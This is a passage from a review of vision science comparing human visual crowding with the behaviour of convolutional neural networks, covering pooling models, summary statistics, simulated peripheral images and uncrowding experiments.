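Researchers disagree about which hallmarks should be used to diagnose crowding. *Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision*, a study of human texture perception, lists two main criteria: Bouma's law and the greater harm done by outer flankers than by inner ones. By these criteria, an ordinary CNN is not a serious candidate for a model of human crowding.

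Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, would drop the second criterion. They argue that any successful recogniser has to cope with clutter, so a model of human vision that shows no crowding should be rejected. But they would not require it to reproduce the difference between inner and outer flankers. Vision scientists believe that this difference comes from the uneven distribution of light receptors in the retina, so a model that deliberately leaves out that unevenness can't be expected to show the difference.

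This seems fair, but the same excuse reaches further than they take it. The growth of crowding with eccentricity may also depend on uneven sampling, so one could excuse an ordinary CNN from Bouma's law on the same grounds. (Outer flankers are a problem for other models too. *Running Large-Scale Simulations on the Neurorobotics Platform to Understand Vision* notes that pooling models in general leave their greater effect unexplained.)

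The remaining hallmarks are size, similarity and confusions with flankers. None of these obviously depends on having a sharp centre and a coarse periphery, so they are the fairest test of an ordinary CNN. Lonnqvist and colleagues also single them out in their abstract as missing, weakened or reversed.

### How much weight the experiment bears

The design has several strengths. Using one target location gives the network something like the instruction people get about where the letter to be named will appear. The design also tests three architectures rather than one. The small network and DenseNet-121 identify unflanked letters accurately enough that a later drop in accuracy can't be explained by a failure to learn the letters, which was a fair criticism of the earlier digit networks.

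Using a single location makes a difference between inner and outer flankers hard to interpret, though. Along the horizontal midline, an outer flanker 45 pixels from the target is 101 pixels from the centre of the image and only 11 pixels from the edge, while the matching inner flanker is 11 pixels from the centre. Filters near an edge run partly off the picture, so the border could cause the difference, as it apparently did with the digits. Training at several positions, with more empty space around them, would have shown whether it did.

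The researchers also trained only a few copies of each network, and one VGG-16 run failed to converge, meaning that it never reached a working solution. Training begins from random weights, so two copies of the same design can end up with different filters and different weaknesses. Testing one copy on thousands of images gives a very precise description of that copy but little information about others, just as testing one person ten thousand times would reveal little about other people. Interference reaches so much farther in one case than the other that the difference between people and the small network would probably remain despite some variation between copies, but finer effects, such as those of S and H, might not.

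A network can come to rely on backgrounds as well as letters, which is another possible source of trouble. The researchers ran a test with the backgrounds flipped vertically. Flipping moves every detail of the background relative to the letter but keeps the same colours and much the same texture. The test therefore checks whether a network depends on the exact background it trained with, but it can't show how the network would do on a different kind of background.

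The human data came from published experiments that used different images from the network test. Those experiments also differ from the network test, and from one another, in typeface, number of possible answers and the definition of a threshold. Such differences can change the human slope by a factor of two, which is small compared with a factor of eight, so the conclusion about reach holds up well for the small network. The comparison is less secure for similarity, where the human effect is moderate and depends on the exact letters and how long they are shown.

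The experiment is good evidence that these networks, which were trained on isolated letters, don't show crowding the way people do. It is weaker evidence about CNNs in general.

### Later tests

In *How crowding challenges (feedforward) convolutional neural networks*, a poster for the annual meeting of the Vision Sciences Society, Lönnqvist, Doerig and colleagues (2021) report that feedforward CNNs do not reproduce invariance to size or confusions between target and flanker. The letter experiment found the same two failures. The poster also reports that the networks do not show uncrowding.

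This is the closest thing to a replication, but it is only partly independent because Ben Lonnqvist is an author of both works, though with different co-authors. The published abstract gives no accuracies and doesn't identify the feedforward networks, so readers can't tell whether the effect sizes agree. It also omits polarity and the positions of the flankers.

Bornet, Doerig and colleagues (2021), in *Shrinking Bouma's window*, avoided the problem of mismatched images by giving seven models the displays that an earlier experiment had shown to people. The task was to report whether a target bar, 6 degrees from fixation, was tilted 5 degrees to the left or right of vertical. In the simplest displays, four flanking bars, all vertical or all horizontal, surrounded the target at various distances. People's performance followed Bouma's law, and horizontal flankers, which look less like the target,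 impaired it less than vertical ones did.

Six of the models reproduced the human results for these displays, and only AlexNet did not. AlexNet also failed to match people when the target stood in a grid of 284 other bars. In that test, the researchers changed the proportion of vertical bars, which is another way to vary how much the flankers resemble the target.

The researchers judged each match by whether the model's results had the same overall shape as the human ones, which makes close cases debatable. Before comparing the models, they adjusted each one to about 67% accuracy on one kind of crowded display, so AlexNet's failure isn't simply due to the task being too hard or too easy for it.

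Bornet and colleagues did not test VGG or newer designs on these displays. They expect the same failure, because those networks also pool and because other research has found that CNNs of different designs make similar errors. The three networks in the letter experiment shared a general pattern, which supports this expectation, but the AlexNet-like network and DenseNet-121 differed greatly in robustness. AlexNet is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much a flanker will hurt another CNN.

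In the most recent test, *Divergent Developmental Trajectories of Visual Acuity and Crowding*, Arslan, Yildirim-Keleş and Toprak (2026) built some of the unevenness of human vision into a network. It had a sharp centre, first-stage filters like those of the visual cortex, and higher layers whose maturity they could adjust. They measured its critical spacing at three simulated stages of childhood. With mature early layers and immature higher ones, the network had adult-like acuity but a large critical spacing. With all its layers mature, both were adult-like. In children, too, acuity matures before critical spacing does.

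So a network designed for the purpose can reproduce a human critical spacing separately from acuity. Enlarging the pooling regions in the higher layers made the critical spacing *smaller*, although wider pooling might be expected to mix in more of the flankers. The conference abstract gives no figures and does not cover size, polarity or confusions, so the network may match people on spacing but differ from them in those other respects.

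*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) gives other groups some of the material for a broader check. It provides image sets and code for testing networks on 30 findings from the psychology of vision, including crowding and uncrowding. Its crowding images show a vernier among various shapes, so researchers can use them to test whether extra flankers help, but testing letter size, polarity or the naming of flankers would require new images.

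The evidence for these differences between networks and people therefore varies in strength. Networks' lack of size invariance and of human-like confusions has been found twice, in work that shares an author. Evidence from letters and tilted bars suggests that networks do not match the human effect of spacing, but for both stimuli it comes mainly from AlexNet or a close relative. The results on similarity agree for letters and bars, but those for handwritten digits partly conflict with them. Later studies of ordinary CNNs do not clearly replicate the findings on radial versus tangential flankers or on inner versus outer ones.

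## Can pooling explain crowding in both people and networks?

Pooling explains more about crowding in people than in networks. Pooling models dominate theories of human crowding, and they explain much of what people can and can't recognise in the periphery, though not how the periphery looks to them. Most CNNs also pool, but their pooling differs from the kind in these models, and a network given images with human-like pooling already applied still doesn't behave like a person.

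*Beyond Bouma's window* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic account of crowding. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges in small parts of the visual field. Neurons in V2, the next area, combine signals from many V1 neurons, and later areas combine those signals again. To respond to a square anywhere in its receptive field, a neuron must combine signals from lines across that whole receptive field. If a second object falls there, signals from its lines are included too. On this view, crowding is a side effect of the tolerance for position that makes recognition possible.

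### A toy model

Suppose the target is a bar that leans right or left, with a signal of +1 or −1. Beside it stand *k* upright bars, which give no evidence either way and have a signal of 0. The visual system averages all the bars inside a window:

average = ±1/(*k* + 1).

It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the observer answers "right" if the result is positive. The answer is correct unless the noise pushes the result across zero, so

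accuracy = Φ((1/(*k* + 1)) / 0.5) = Φ(2/(*k* + 1)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Without flankers, accuracy is Φ(2), or about 98%. One flanker halves the signal and brings accuracy down to Φ(1), about 84%. Two flankers bring it to Φ(0.67), about 75%, and nine to 58%.

If the pooling window grows with eccentricity, the model also produces a crude form of Bouma's law. For example, a flanker could sit 3 degrees to each side of the target, with a window that extends from the target by half the eccentricity. At an eccentricity of 4 degrees, the window extends 2 degrees and excludes both flankers, so accuracy stays at 98%. At 10 degrees, it extends 5 degrees and includes them, and accuracy is 75%. Human accuracy changes more gradually, as the model's would if the window had soft edges.

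Adding flankers inside the window can only lower this model's accuracy, because each one makes 2/(*k* + 1) smaller, and flankers outside the window have no effect. The model therefore can't produce uncrowding, and the more elaborate pooling models that Doerig's team tested couldn't either.

The loss of accuracy depends on where noise enters. Without noise, two flankers would shrink the average to a third of the target's signal, but its sign would always be correct. If noise affected only the target, before averaging, the flankers would shrink signal and noise equally and accuracy would stay at 98%. If each bar had its own noise, accuracy with two flankers would be Φ(2/√3), about 88%. Only noise added after pooling gives the full drop to 75%.

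This matters for the comparison with networks because an ordinary CNN adds no random noise after training. Average pooling in a CNN also divides by the number of positions in the window, whether they hold flankers or blank background. A truly neutral flanker would therefore not reduce the network's accuracy, and flankers can do so only by contributing signals of their own. Suppose the two flankers each lean left or right at random, with no noise anywhere. The average has the wrong sign when both lean the opposite way from the target, which happens a quarter of the time. Accuracy is again 75%, but the errors now come from the flankers' signals.

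A CNN's pooling windows don't widen with eccentricity either, so the toy model's version of Bouma's law doesn't carry over to it.

### Averages, maxima and substitutions

Different kinds of pooling can give the same accuracy but different errors. For example, an observer might be shown a ring with a gap at the top, next to rings whose gaps are rotated 30 degrees from the top. If the visual system averages the angles, the observer should report a gap between those two positions.

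Maximum pooling keeps only the strongest response to each feature. If the network in the toy case has one filter for each direction of lean, upright flankers activate neither filter and do no harm. A flanker that leans the opposite way from the target activates the second filter as strongly as the target activates the first, so the network performs at chance. If the flanker is bolder than the target, the network outputs the flanker's direction, which fits the harm that bold typeset letters did to the digit networks. Maximum pooling can also combine a stroke from one letter with a curve from another, producing a letter that isn't in the image.

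According to substitution theories, the visual system registers the objects but loses track of which one was where. The observer should then report a flanker exactly as it was, never something between the flanker and the target.

Under crowding, people sometimes report a mix of the target and its flankers, and sometimes report a flanker instead. *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision* used rings with gaps to test three groups: adults in peripheral vision, and children with and without a lazy eye at the centre of gaze. When the target and flanker orientations differed by 30 degrees, errors in all three groups mostly fell between the two. When they differed by 90 degrees, errors mostly matched the flankers. A pooling model described these errors better than a model that only added random noise to the target's orientation.

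One mechanism can produce both patterns. In a *population code*, each neuron prefers one angle and responds less to angles further from it, so a ring produces a hump of activity across the population. Pooling adds the target's hump to the flanker's. If both humps are bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, they merge into a single peak when they are no more than 40 degrees apart. A difference of 30 degrees therefore gives one peak in the middle, while a difference of 90 degrees leaves two, and an observer who picks the wrong one reports the flanker. William Harrison and Peter Bex built a model of this general kind in 2015. According to their abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Study Points to Possible Source of Peripheral Vision Problems*, a simple population code produces the diverse errors people make.

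Rosenholtz and colleagues make a similar argument about more complex objects. In one experiment they discuss, people struggled to report the expression of a face in the middle of a group, yet that face still influenced their judgement of the group's average expression. The experimenters took this as evidence against pooling, because information that pooling had destroyed could not contribute to the average. Rosenholtz and colleagues reply that this objection applies only to models that pool a few features. A model that pools about a thousand features can preserve a recognisable object in the wrong place.

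Keshvari and Rosenholtz (2016), in *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding*, apply the same idea to conflicting experimental results. Some results suggest that crowding mixes up simple features such as colour and orientation, while others suggest that it mixes up whole letters. A model that pools continuous measurements of the image can account for both.

Reports of flankers are therefore poor evidence against pooling. The CNNs in the letter experiment could still be pooling, even though they lacked the human tendency to report flankers.

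### From averages to summary statistics

Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz (2009), in *A summary-statistic representation in peripheral vision explains visual crowding*, object that a model that averages orientations, as Parkes and colleagues proposed in 2001, can't predict how well someone will name a letter among other letters. They also question the evidence for that model. The 2001 displays contained several tilted targets, and people couldn't tell from location which items were the targets, so they may have averaged because it was a sensible strategy.

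Balas and colleagues propose that the brain describes each region of the periphery by a long list of *summary statistics*, as one might describe a texture. Their approach developed into the Texture Tiling Model, which covers the whole visual field with overlapping regions. *Demystifying visual awareness* explains the model's two stages. The first resembles V1 and produces maps of where the image contains vertical, horizontal and oblique structure at several sizes. The second multiplies pairs of maps, position by position, and averages the products over each region.

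To see what the multiplication adds, consider a region with four positions where the vertical and horizontal maps are both 1, 1, 0, 0. Each map averages 0.5, and so do their products. If the horizontal map is instead 0, 0, 1, 1, each map still averages 0.5, but the products average 0. The average product therefore distinguishes strokes that meet, as in a corner, from strokes that lie apart, though it doesn't record where in the region they meet. The full set has about 1,000 statistics, including the distribution of brightness and correlations between neighbouring positions and between coarse and fine detail.

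The pooling regions grow in proportion to eccentricity, which matches Bouma's law and the growth of receptive fields in the cortex. Pooling is usually explained as a response to limited capacity. Balas and colleagues describe a bottleneck that forces the visual system to encode most of the visual field coarsely, and an observer who needs the detail can move their eyes.

Large regions alone don't guarantee a loss of information. Suppose each region averages three neighbouring positions, and a region is centred on every position. The difference between two adjacent averages, multiplied by three, is the exact difference between two positions in the image. Starting from a blank border, a later stage could use these differences to work out the whole image. Rosenholtz and colleagues therefore specify that the centres of the regions must lie some distance apart, and note that a pooling model would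 otherwise predict no crowding. For the same reason, a pooling step in a CNN that moves its window by one pixel at a time discards much less information than one that halves the width of the map.

The effect of similarity between target and flankers is harder for pooling to explain. Flankers that resemble the target interfere from farther away, and a pooling window of fixed size doesn't obviously explain why. Skoczek and colleagues say that such effects complicate attempts to tie the distance over which crowding occurs to cortical anatomy. Rosenholtz and colleagues answer that pooling many features produces some similarity effects without any change in the pooling regions. Other similarity effects may have little to do with crowding, since observers can also tell more easily which object to report when the target looks different from its neighbours.

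### Testing the statistics with synthetic images

It's hard to tell from a list of 1,000 statistics whether a person could name a letter, so Balas and colleagues turned the statistics back into pictures, which they call "mongrels". A program measures the statistics of a crowded display, then adjusts an arbitrary starting image, such as random noise, until its statistics approximately match the display's. People then look straight at the mongrels and try to do the original task.

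The reasoning resembles a test of a colour-blindness simulator. If people with normal colour vision fail on the simulated images wherever colour-blind people fail on the originals, the simulator has removed the right information, even if the simulated images don't look exactly as the originals do to a colour-blind person. Balas and colleagues found that a task's difficulty with mongrels correlated with its difficulty under crowding.

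A second summary-statistic model dates from 2011. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, call it the FS-model. It uses similar statistics and has an adjustable *scale factor*, the diameter of a region divided by its eccentricity. With a scale factor of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from fixation is 5 degrees wide.

In a crowding test of the FS-model, five people named a letter between two flankers, 6 degrees from fixation. They then looked directly at synthetic versions of the displays. With a scale factor of 0.5, they did almost exactly as well as they had in the periphery. With 0.4 they did about 15 percentage points better, and with 0.6 about 27 points worse. This strongly supports pooling as an account of letter crowding, because a modest change in the scale factor, and so in the size of the pooling regions, spoils the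 match.

The researchers also looked for *metamers*, images that differ physically but look the same. Four people compared pairs of synthetic images made from the same photograph, and began to see a difference when the scale factor exceeded about 0.48. In recordings from monkeys, the corresponding ratio for receptive fields was about 0.21 in V1 and 0.46 in V2, so the researchers proposed that the information is lost in V2.

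Wallis and colleagues noticed that the observers in this second test never saw the original photographs. This was a gap because two patches of random noise can be hard to tell apart even if neither looks like the scene whose brightness and contrast they match. The team therefore showed eight people three images in a row, sometimes including the original photograph, and asked them to pick the odd one out.

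People easily distinguished the originals from synthetic images at a scale factor of 0.5. For photographs dominated by textures such as grass or gravel, they stopped seeing the difference at about 0.36. For scenes with buildings, faces or text, the estimate was 0.22, which is close to the value for V1. On two of the photographs, people still did well at 0.25, the smallest scale factor the team could generate. If the brain applies the same regions to every image, they would have to be small enough for the most demanding image, and regions that small would discard very little.

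In another experiment, four people tried to detect a circular patch of scrambled texture centred 6 degrees from fixation. They were near chance when the patch replaced part of a texture, even with a patch radius of almost 5 degrees, but readily detected the three largest sizes when it replaced part of a scene with objects and edges. Wallis and colleagues suggest that the visual system first groups and segments the image, and that a model with fixed regions lacks this step. They point out that current CNNs lack it too.

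Defenders of summary statistics can reply that they set out to explain which tasks people can do, as the colour-blindness analogy makes clear. Wallis and colleagues accept this and say their results don't undermine the evidence on performance. But they regard appearance as the stricter test, because a model that preserved a scene's appearance should also preserve the information needed for peripheral tasks, while the reverse doesn't follow.

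Another possible reply is that the models use the wrong statistics. Wallis and colleagues tried features from VGG-19, a CNN, and scenes were still harder to match than textures. They can't rule out that other features would work. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers, a newer kind of network, and found that the transformers matched human texture discrimination better in at least some respects. Better features may be available, but this comparison used textures, which pooling models already handle fairly well.

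*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) still recommends the pooling account for studying how people read charts. It describes images with equal statistics as perceptually equivalent, at least to the early and middle stages of vision. Given the experiments with original photographs, this claim is safer when applied to what people can do with an image than to how the image looks.

### Where the brain loses the information

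If pooling discards information about the target, brain activity should carry less of it when the target is crowded. Yildirim, Jang and Tong (2026), in *fMRI decoding reveals that visual crowding leads to information loss*, tested this with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Participants did a colour task at the centre of gaze while a digit appeared in the near periphery between flanking digits. The flankers had either the same polarity (black or white) as the target, which makes crowding severe, or the opposite polarity. The researchers then tested how well a decoder could identify the target digit from activity in the part of each visual area that represented its location.

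The strength of the response was the same in both conditions, but the decoder did better when the flankers had the opposite polarity. This was true in all four areas tested, from V1 to V4. Because the participants were attending to something else, attention to the target can't explain the difference. The decoder could still identify the severely crowded digit in V1 but not in V2, so the loss in V1 was only partial. Later areas may lose further information, or the signal may be harder to decode in V2.

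A loss in V1 is hard to explain with the Texture Tiling Model, which pools after a stage that resembles V1. Recordings from monkey neurons also show such a loss when distractors are close. But functional MRI is slow and each display lasted 12 seconds, so signals sent back from later areas could have contributed to the loss measured in V1. The conference abstract also doesn't report accuracies or the number of participants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

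Other evidence points to a later stage. *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* compared brain maps with crowding distances in about 50 people and found that crowding distance correlated strongly with the size of V4, an area well beyond V1. A correlation across individuals doesn't show that V4 does the pooling, but a theory that places crowding entirely in V1 would have to explain it.

Flankers might also weaken the brain's response to the target. *Suppressive interactions between nearby stimuli in visual cortex reflect crowding* (2025) measured the electrical response that a target produced in the visual cortex. Moving the flankers closer reduced both this response and people's performance, with a similar critical spacing for each. The toy model can't separate suppression from averaging, because dividing the target's signal by *k* + 1 describes both. People's errors can help separate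 them, because suppression alone should leave people guessing, but their answers shift towards the flankers.

### Networks on simulated peripheral images

An ordinary CNN receives a sharp image and does its own pooling. Giving the network only the information that human peripheral vision is thought to keep makes the comparison fairer. In *COCO-Periph*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2024) applied the Texture Tiling Model to COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, to make versions for 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees of eccentricity. Within each version, the pooling regions are the same size everywhere, as if the entire photograph lay at that distance from fixation.

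The networks were object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. The usual score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes. It fell steeply as the simulated eccentricity increased:

| Detector | Original | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-FocalNet-Large | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| Faster-RCNN (ResNet-50) | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
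| Same design, trained on original and transformed images | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

These scores exaggerate the failure, because the transformation can move an object out of its labelled box. Harrington and colleagues therefore designed a simpler task for people and networks. It used 26 pairs of photographs, identical except that an object had been digitally removed from one copy. Ten people saw both copies, with an eye tracker checking their gaze, and said which one contained the object. For the networks, the researchers added up the detection scores around the object's location and counted the trial as correct if the total was higher for the copy with the object. They enlarged the box to allow for movement and did not require the right label.

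People still did better than every detector. Human accuracy fell to 75% at an eccentricity more than 5 degrees greater than the detectors' accuracy did. Human accuracy declined gradually, while many detectors did well at 5 degrees and then dropped sharply to chance. In a control experiment, people performed much the same on the transformed images as they had on the originals in the periphery. The transformed images therefore contained enough information for the task, but the detectors failed to use it.

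The unfamiliar images were part of the problem. Training a detector from scratch on the original and transformed photographs moved its 75% point outwards by nearly 5 degrees. Its accuracy still fell more steeply than people's, so Harrington and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity isn't the only cause. The training also seems to have taught the detector to locate objects more than to identify them. When the researchers gave it the object's location and scored only recognition, it did worse than the same design trained on ordinary photographs.

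The result on clutter bears most directly on crowding. People's 75% point moved closer to fixation as the number of labelled objects in the photograph increased. The detectors showed no strong relationship of this kind, even after training on the transformed images, in which pooling had already mixed nearby objects together. The number of objects is a rough measure of clutter because it ignores their distance from the target. A modest effect could also easily have gone unnoticed, because there were only 26 photographs and the detectors failed at fairly small eccentricities even in sparse scenes.

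The group's earlier paper, *Object Detection in Deep Neural Networks Differs from Humans in the Periphery*, also found no human-like effect of clutter. It concludes that changing the input isn't enough and that the network's later stages may have to change too. This is consistent with the pooling account, which describes what information reaches the later stages but not how well they use it.

### Letters with their parts out of place

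Networks can handle displaced features much better than people can if the task is simple and the networks have been trained on it. In *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, Zhu and Baldwin (2026) built letters from small striped patches called wavelets, which resemble the patterns that V1 neurons respond to. In "cortical scrambling", they shifted each patch by a random amount. In "subcortical scrambling", they shifted the smaller units that make up each patch, which also blurred its orientation. In a third condition, they left the letter intact and added visual noise.

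Twenty people identified the letter, which was always d, m, o or z. The researchers measured how much distortion reduced their accuracy to 62%. They then trained 24 CNNs on the distorted letters, 20 of their own design and four well-known ones pretrained on photographs, and took the same measurement.

The "relative efficiency" of human vision is the human threshold divided by the networks' threshold. It was 51% for noise, 13% for cortical scrambling and 9% for subcortical scrambling, so the networks tolerated about twice as much noise as people and roughly eight to eleven times as much scrambling. The networks had been trained on these exact distortions, which helped considerably, since networks trained on one kind of distortion did worse on another.

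Zhu and Baldwin also removed patches at random until the networks did no better than people. The networks needed only 4% of the patches to match human performance with noise or cortical scrambling, and 18% with subcortical scrambling. By this measure, people come closer to the networks on subcortical scrambling than on cortical scrambling, but the reverse is true when the measure is the amount of distortion tolerated.

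These letters had no flankers, so the experiment didn't measure crowding. It did test one step of the pooling account, the loss of exact position, and showed that a CNN can still recognise a letter after that loss. In crowding, the observer also has to work out which features belong to the target, which isn't necessary when a letter appears alone. When the networks were matched to human accuracy on the scrambled letters, their pattern of errors still differed from people's. Removing patches brought the pattern somewhat closer to the human one for subcortical scrambling, but not for cortical scrambling.

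## Do extra flankers ever help a network, as they help people?

Adding flankers to a crowded display can help people a great deal. It did not help AlexNet or two versions of ResNet50, a deeper network, in the most direct tests of the effect. This difference is harder to explain away than the ones in spacing or letter size. A network with pooling regions of the right width might reproduce Bouma's law, but a network that only mixes more flankers into the target's signal can't benefit from them.

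### One square and seven squares

In the usual demonstration, a person views a vernier 9 degrees from fixation. The threshold is the smallest sideways offset that the person can judge correctly 75% of the time, so a lower threshold means better performance. For a vernier alone, the threshold is a little under 200 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Adding a square outline around the vernier makes the threshold several times higher. In experiments published between 2012 and 2016, Mauro Manassi and colleagues added three more squares on each side, and the threshold fell almost to its unflanked level.

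Some of the helpful squares are very far away. In a later version of the experiment, Choung, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting (un)crowding*, started with squares 2 degrees wide and half a degree apart. A row of seven such squares spans

7 × 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 17 degrees,

so its ends are 8.5 degrees from the vernier. Bouma's law puts the limit of interference at 4.5 degrees. The outermost squares lie entirely beyond that limit, yet they affect the judgement of an offset about 150 times smaller than 8.5 degrees.

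The arrangement of the flankers matters as well as their number. If stars alternate with the squares along the row, the benefit disappears. In displays with three rows of seven shapes, shifting the middle row can turn weak crowding into strong crowding without changing the shapes. *Grouping, pooling, and when bigger is better in visual crowding* (Manassi, Sayim and Herzog, 2012) links such results to perceptual grouping, the tendency to see some elements as belonging together. On this account, extra flankers increase crowding if the target groups with them and reduce it if the target stands apart.

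The result is odd because the outer squares do cause crowding, though not of the vernier. *The Irreducibility of Vision* (2022) describes a test in which people judged whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall. Three squares on each side made this much harder. A square also makes a vernier inside it harder to judge. When the two displays were combined, people judged the vernier almost as well as when it appeared alone, although the extra squares might have been expected to make it harder still.

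Manassi's group suggested in 2013 that the outer squares crowd the central one and so weaken its effect on the vernier. But Choung's team found that a horizontal row crowded the central square more than a vertical column did, so by this explanation the vernier should have been easier to judge in the row. With three squares, it was easier to judge in the column.

Choung and colleagues also kept the central square whole while reducing the others to only their vertical sides or only their horizontal sides. Overall, whole squares gave lower thresholds than either set of lines. The benefit therefore can't come just from vertical lines suppressing each other, or just from horizontal lines joining into a long contour.

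Across the 28 people in their measurements, one square raised the threshold to about 12 times its unflanked level, and a grid of 35 squares brought it down to about 4 times that level, a large but incomplete recovery. The team excluded nine of the 37 people it calibrated because a single square did not crowd them strongly enough, so the averages describe people who are especially prone to this kind of crowding.

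The effect also varies with the layout. A horizontal row of three squares gave no clear benefit, contrary to earlier results, though a row of seven did. When the researchers tilted the whole display by 45 degrees, rows of up to seven squares didn't help, but the grid of 35 still did. Uncrowding is real and large, but a network shouldn't fail the test just because it doesn't show the effect with one particular row of three squares.

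Display time may also matter. *Dynamics of vision* (2025) compared flankers made of lines, rectangles and drawings of cubes, shown for 20 or 160 milliseconds. The differences between flankers depended on the duration, and at 160 milliseconds, rectangles and cubes crowded the vernier less than lines did. The study concludes that grouping takes longer than crowding.

### Twelve models and forty displays

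In 2019, Doerig and colleagues tested 12 models of vision to see which could produce uncrowding. They collected 40 displays from earlier experiments on people and sorted them into 11 categories, such as squares, circles, stars, lines and irregular shapes. Each category included a display with a vernier alone, one with a crowded vernier, and at least one in which extra elements helped. Some models were too slow to run on every display, and AlexNet was tested only on the squares.

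The models produce different kinds of output, so the researchers couldn't score them all the same way. For some, they looked at synthetic images and judged whether the offset was still visible. For others, they measured how closely the model's output for a flanked vernier matched its output for a lone one. They asked only whether performance drops with one flanker and then recovers with several.

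| Model | How the researchers scored it | Uncrowding |
|---|---|---|
| Texture Tiling Model, and the same statistics over the whole image | Visibility of the offset in synthetic images | None |
| Epitomes (replaces repeated patches with one exemplar) | Visibility of the offset, and the difference between left and right versions | None |
| Deep textures (statistics of CNN features) | Five people judged the offset in synthetic images | No useful test: people were at chance even for a lone vernier |
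| Wilson–Cowan network (excitatory and inhibitory neurons) | Match to the lone vernier, converted to a threshold | Squares, and slightly for one set of irregular shapes |
| Zhaoping's model of V1 | Match to the lone vernier | None |
| Hierarchical sparse selection (reads only a quarter of its units) | Accuracy of a classifier | None |
| Fourier model (describes the image as waves) | Match to the lone vernier | Lines or simple groupings, depending on the filters |
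| AlexNet | Accuracy of decoders | None |
| LAMINART (groups contours) | Match to a vernier template | Six of the nine categories tested |

Apart from the deep textures, every model in the table showed ordinary crowding. The partial successes are weak evidence, because the Wilson–Cowan and Fourier models produced uncrowding in different categories when the researchers changed the settings. The Wilson–Cowan network did best on squares, the category the researchers had used to convert its output into thresholds. Both this network and the V1 model are recurrent, so feedback connections alone don't guarantee uncrowding.

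Unlike the others, LAMINART joins well-aligned edges with illusory contours, which are lines people seem to see across a gap. Signals aimed at parts of the display then spread along the real and illusory contours and assign whatever they reach to a separate group. Only elements in the same group as the vernier interfere with it. A single square is small and close to the vernier, so a signal aimed at the square often reaches the vernier too. A row of seven squares is a wider target, so a signal can reach it without reaching the vernier.

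The averaging model from the discussion of pooling can show why this helps. In that model, a lone target gives 98% accuracy, one flanker gives 84%, and seven give 60%. Suppose the system separates one flanker from the target on 20% of trials, and seven flankers on 90%. Accuracy is then

one flanker: 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 84% ≈ 87%

seven flankers: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 94%.

Seven flankers do more harm when grouping fails, but grouping fails so much less often with seven that they help on average. This conclusion depends on the percentages for separation, which are made up.

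LAMINART has trouble when it forms the wrong contours. It failed on stars and on both sets of irregular shapes, whose edges have more orientations than the eight it can handle. It also sometimes joins squares to stars, which produces uncrowding where people show none. For each display, the researchers also aimed the signals at the place that gave the least crowding, reasoning that people do their best. They argue that wide groups would be easier to hit even with signals aimed at random.

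Doerig and colleagues included AlexNet as an example of local, feedforward pooling. They left the network unchanged and trained a decoder on each of several layers, using 250,000 verniers without flankers. For lone verniers, the decoders reached 100% accuracy in almost all the convolutional layers. With one square, accuracy fell sharply and was above chance in only a few layers. Accuracy was never better with seven squares than with one.

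This was a harsh test because the decoders were trained without flankers. They might have failed because they had not been trained on squares, even if AlexNet's layers still held the offset in a usable form. In the layers where one square already reduced accuracy to chance, the test also could not show whether seven squares interfered more.

### Decoders that have seen flankers

The next experiment, reported in *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2020), dealt with part of this problem by including flankers in every training image. Training again changed only the decoders, which learned to report the vernier's offset. Each training image contained a vernier and, not overlapping it, an array of identical shapes in one to three rows and one to seven columns. The shapes were squares, circles, hexagons, octagons, stars or diamonds.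 In the test images, the flankers surrounded the vernier, as they do in the human experiments.

The decoders were trained with the same shapes, so unfamiliar shapes alone can't explain their failures. But the vernier's position inside a shape was still new.

The researchers tested 72 arrangements of flankers with 6,400 trials each, varying the arrangement's position in the image and adding random noise. They repeated the procedure five times, training new decoders each time but using the same trained AlexNet.

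AlexNet's decoders easily identified the offset of a lone vernier but did worse with one flanker. Increasing the number of identical flankers from one to three, five or seven lowered accuracy further or left it unchanged. Some displays with three flankers gave higher accuracy than some with one, but only because the shapes differed, as when three diamonds were easier than one square. Alternating two shapes made no particular difference, whereas for people it can remove the benefit of a long row. The pattern was similar in all the layers.

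The team repeated the test on ResNet50, which has many more layers than AlexNet, and on a version of ResNet50 that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had trained to rely less on texture. Ordinary CNNs often recognise a cat by its fur as much as by its outline. Geirhos's group had therefore used image processing to swap the textures in the training photographs, so that a cat might have an elephant's skin. Since texture no longer indicated the right label, the network had to rely more on shape.

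Despite its preference for shape, this second ResNet50 did no better than the first, so such a preference doesn't seem to be enough to produce uncrowding. Both behaved much like AlexNet, except that squares did the least harm of all the shapes, whereas in AlexNet they did the most. The explanation offered for AlexNet, that a square's vertical sides resemble the bars of a vernier, evidently doesn't apply to ResNet50.

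Doerig's team concludes that the obstacle is the feedforward design, not the training. The shape-biased network is good evidence against one training-based explanation, reliance on texture, but it leaves many other kinds of training untested. To recognise a cat with elephant skin by its outline, a network has to combine edges over a large area, but it doesn't have to separate a small object from a row of larger ones.

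### Below chance with diamonds

In both versions of ResNet50, when a diamond surrounded the vernier, decoders scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The diamond had reversed the signal about the vernier's offset without destroying it. A decoder that scores reliably below 50% must still be receiving information about the offset, because reversing all its answers would give a score above 50%.

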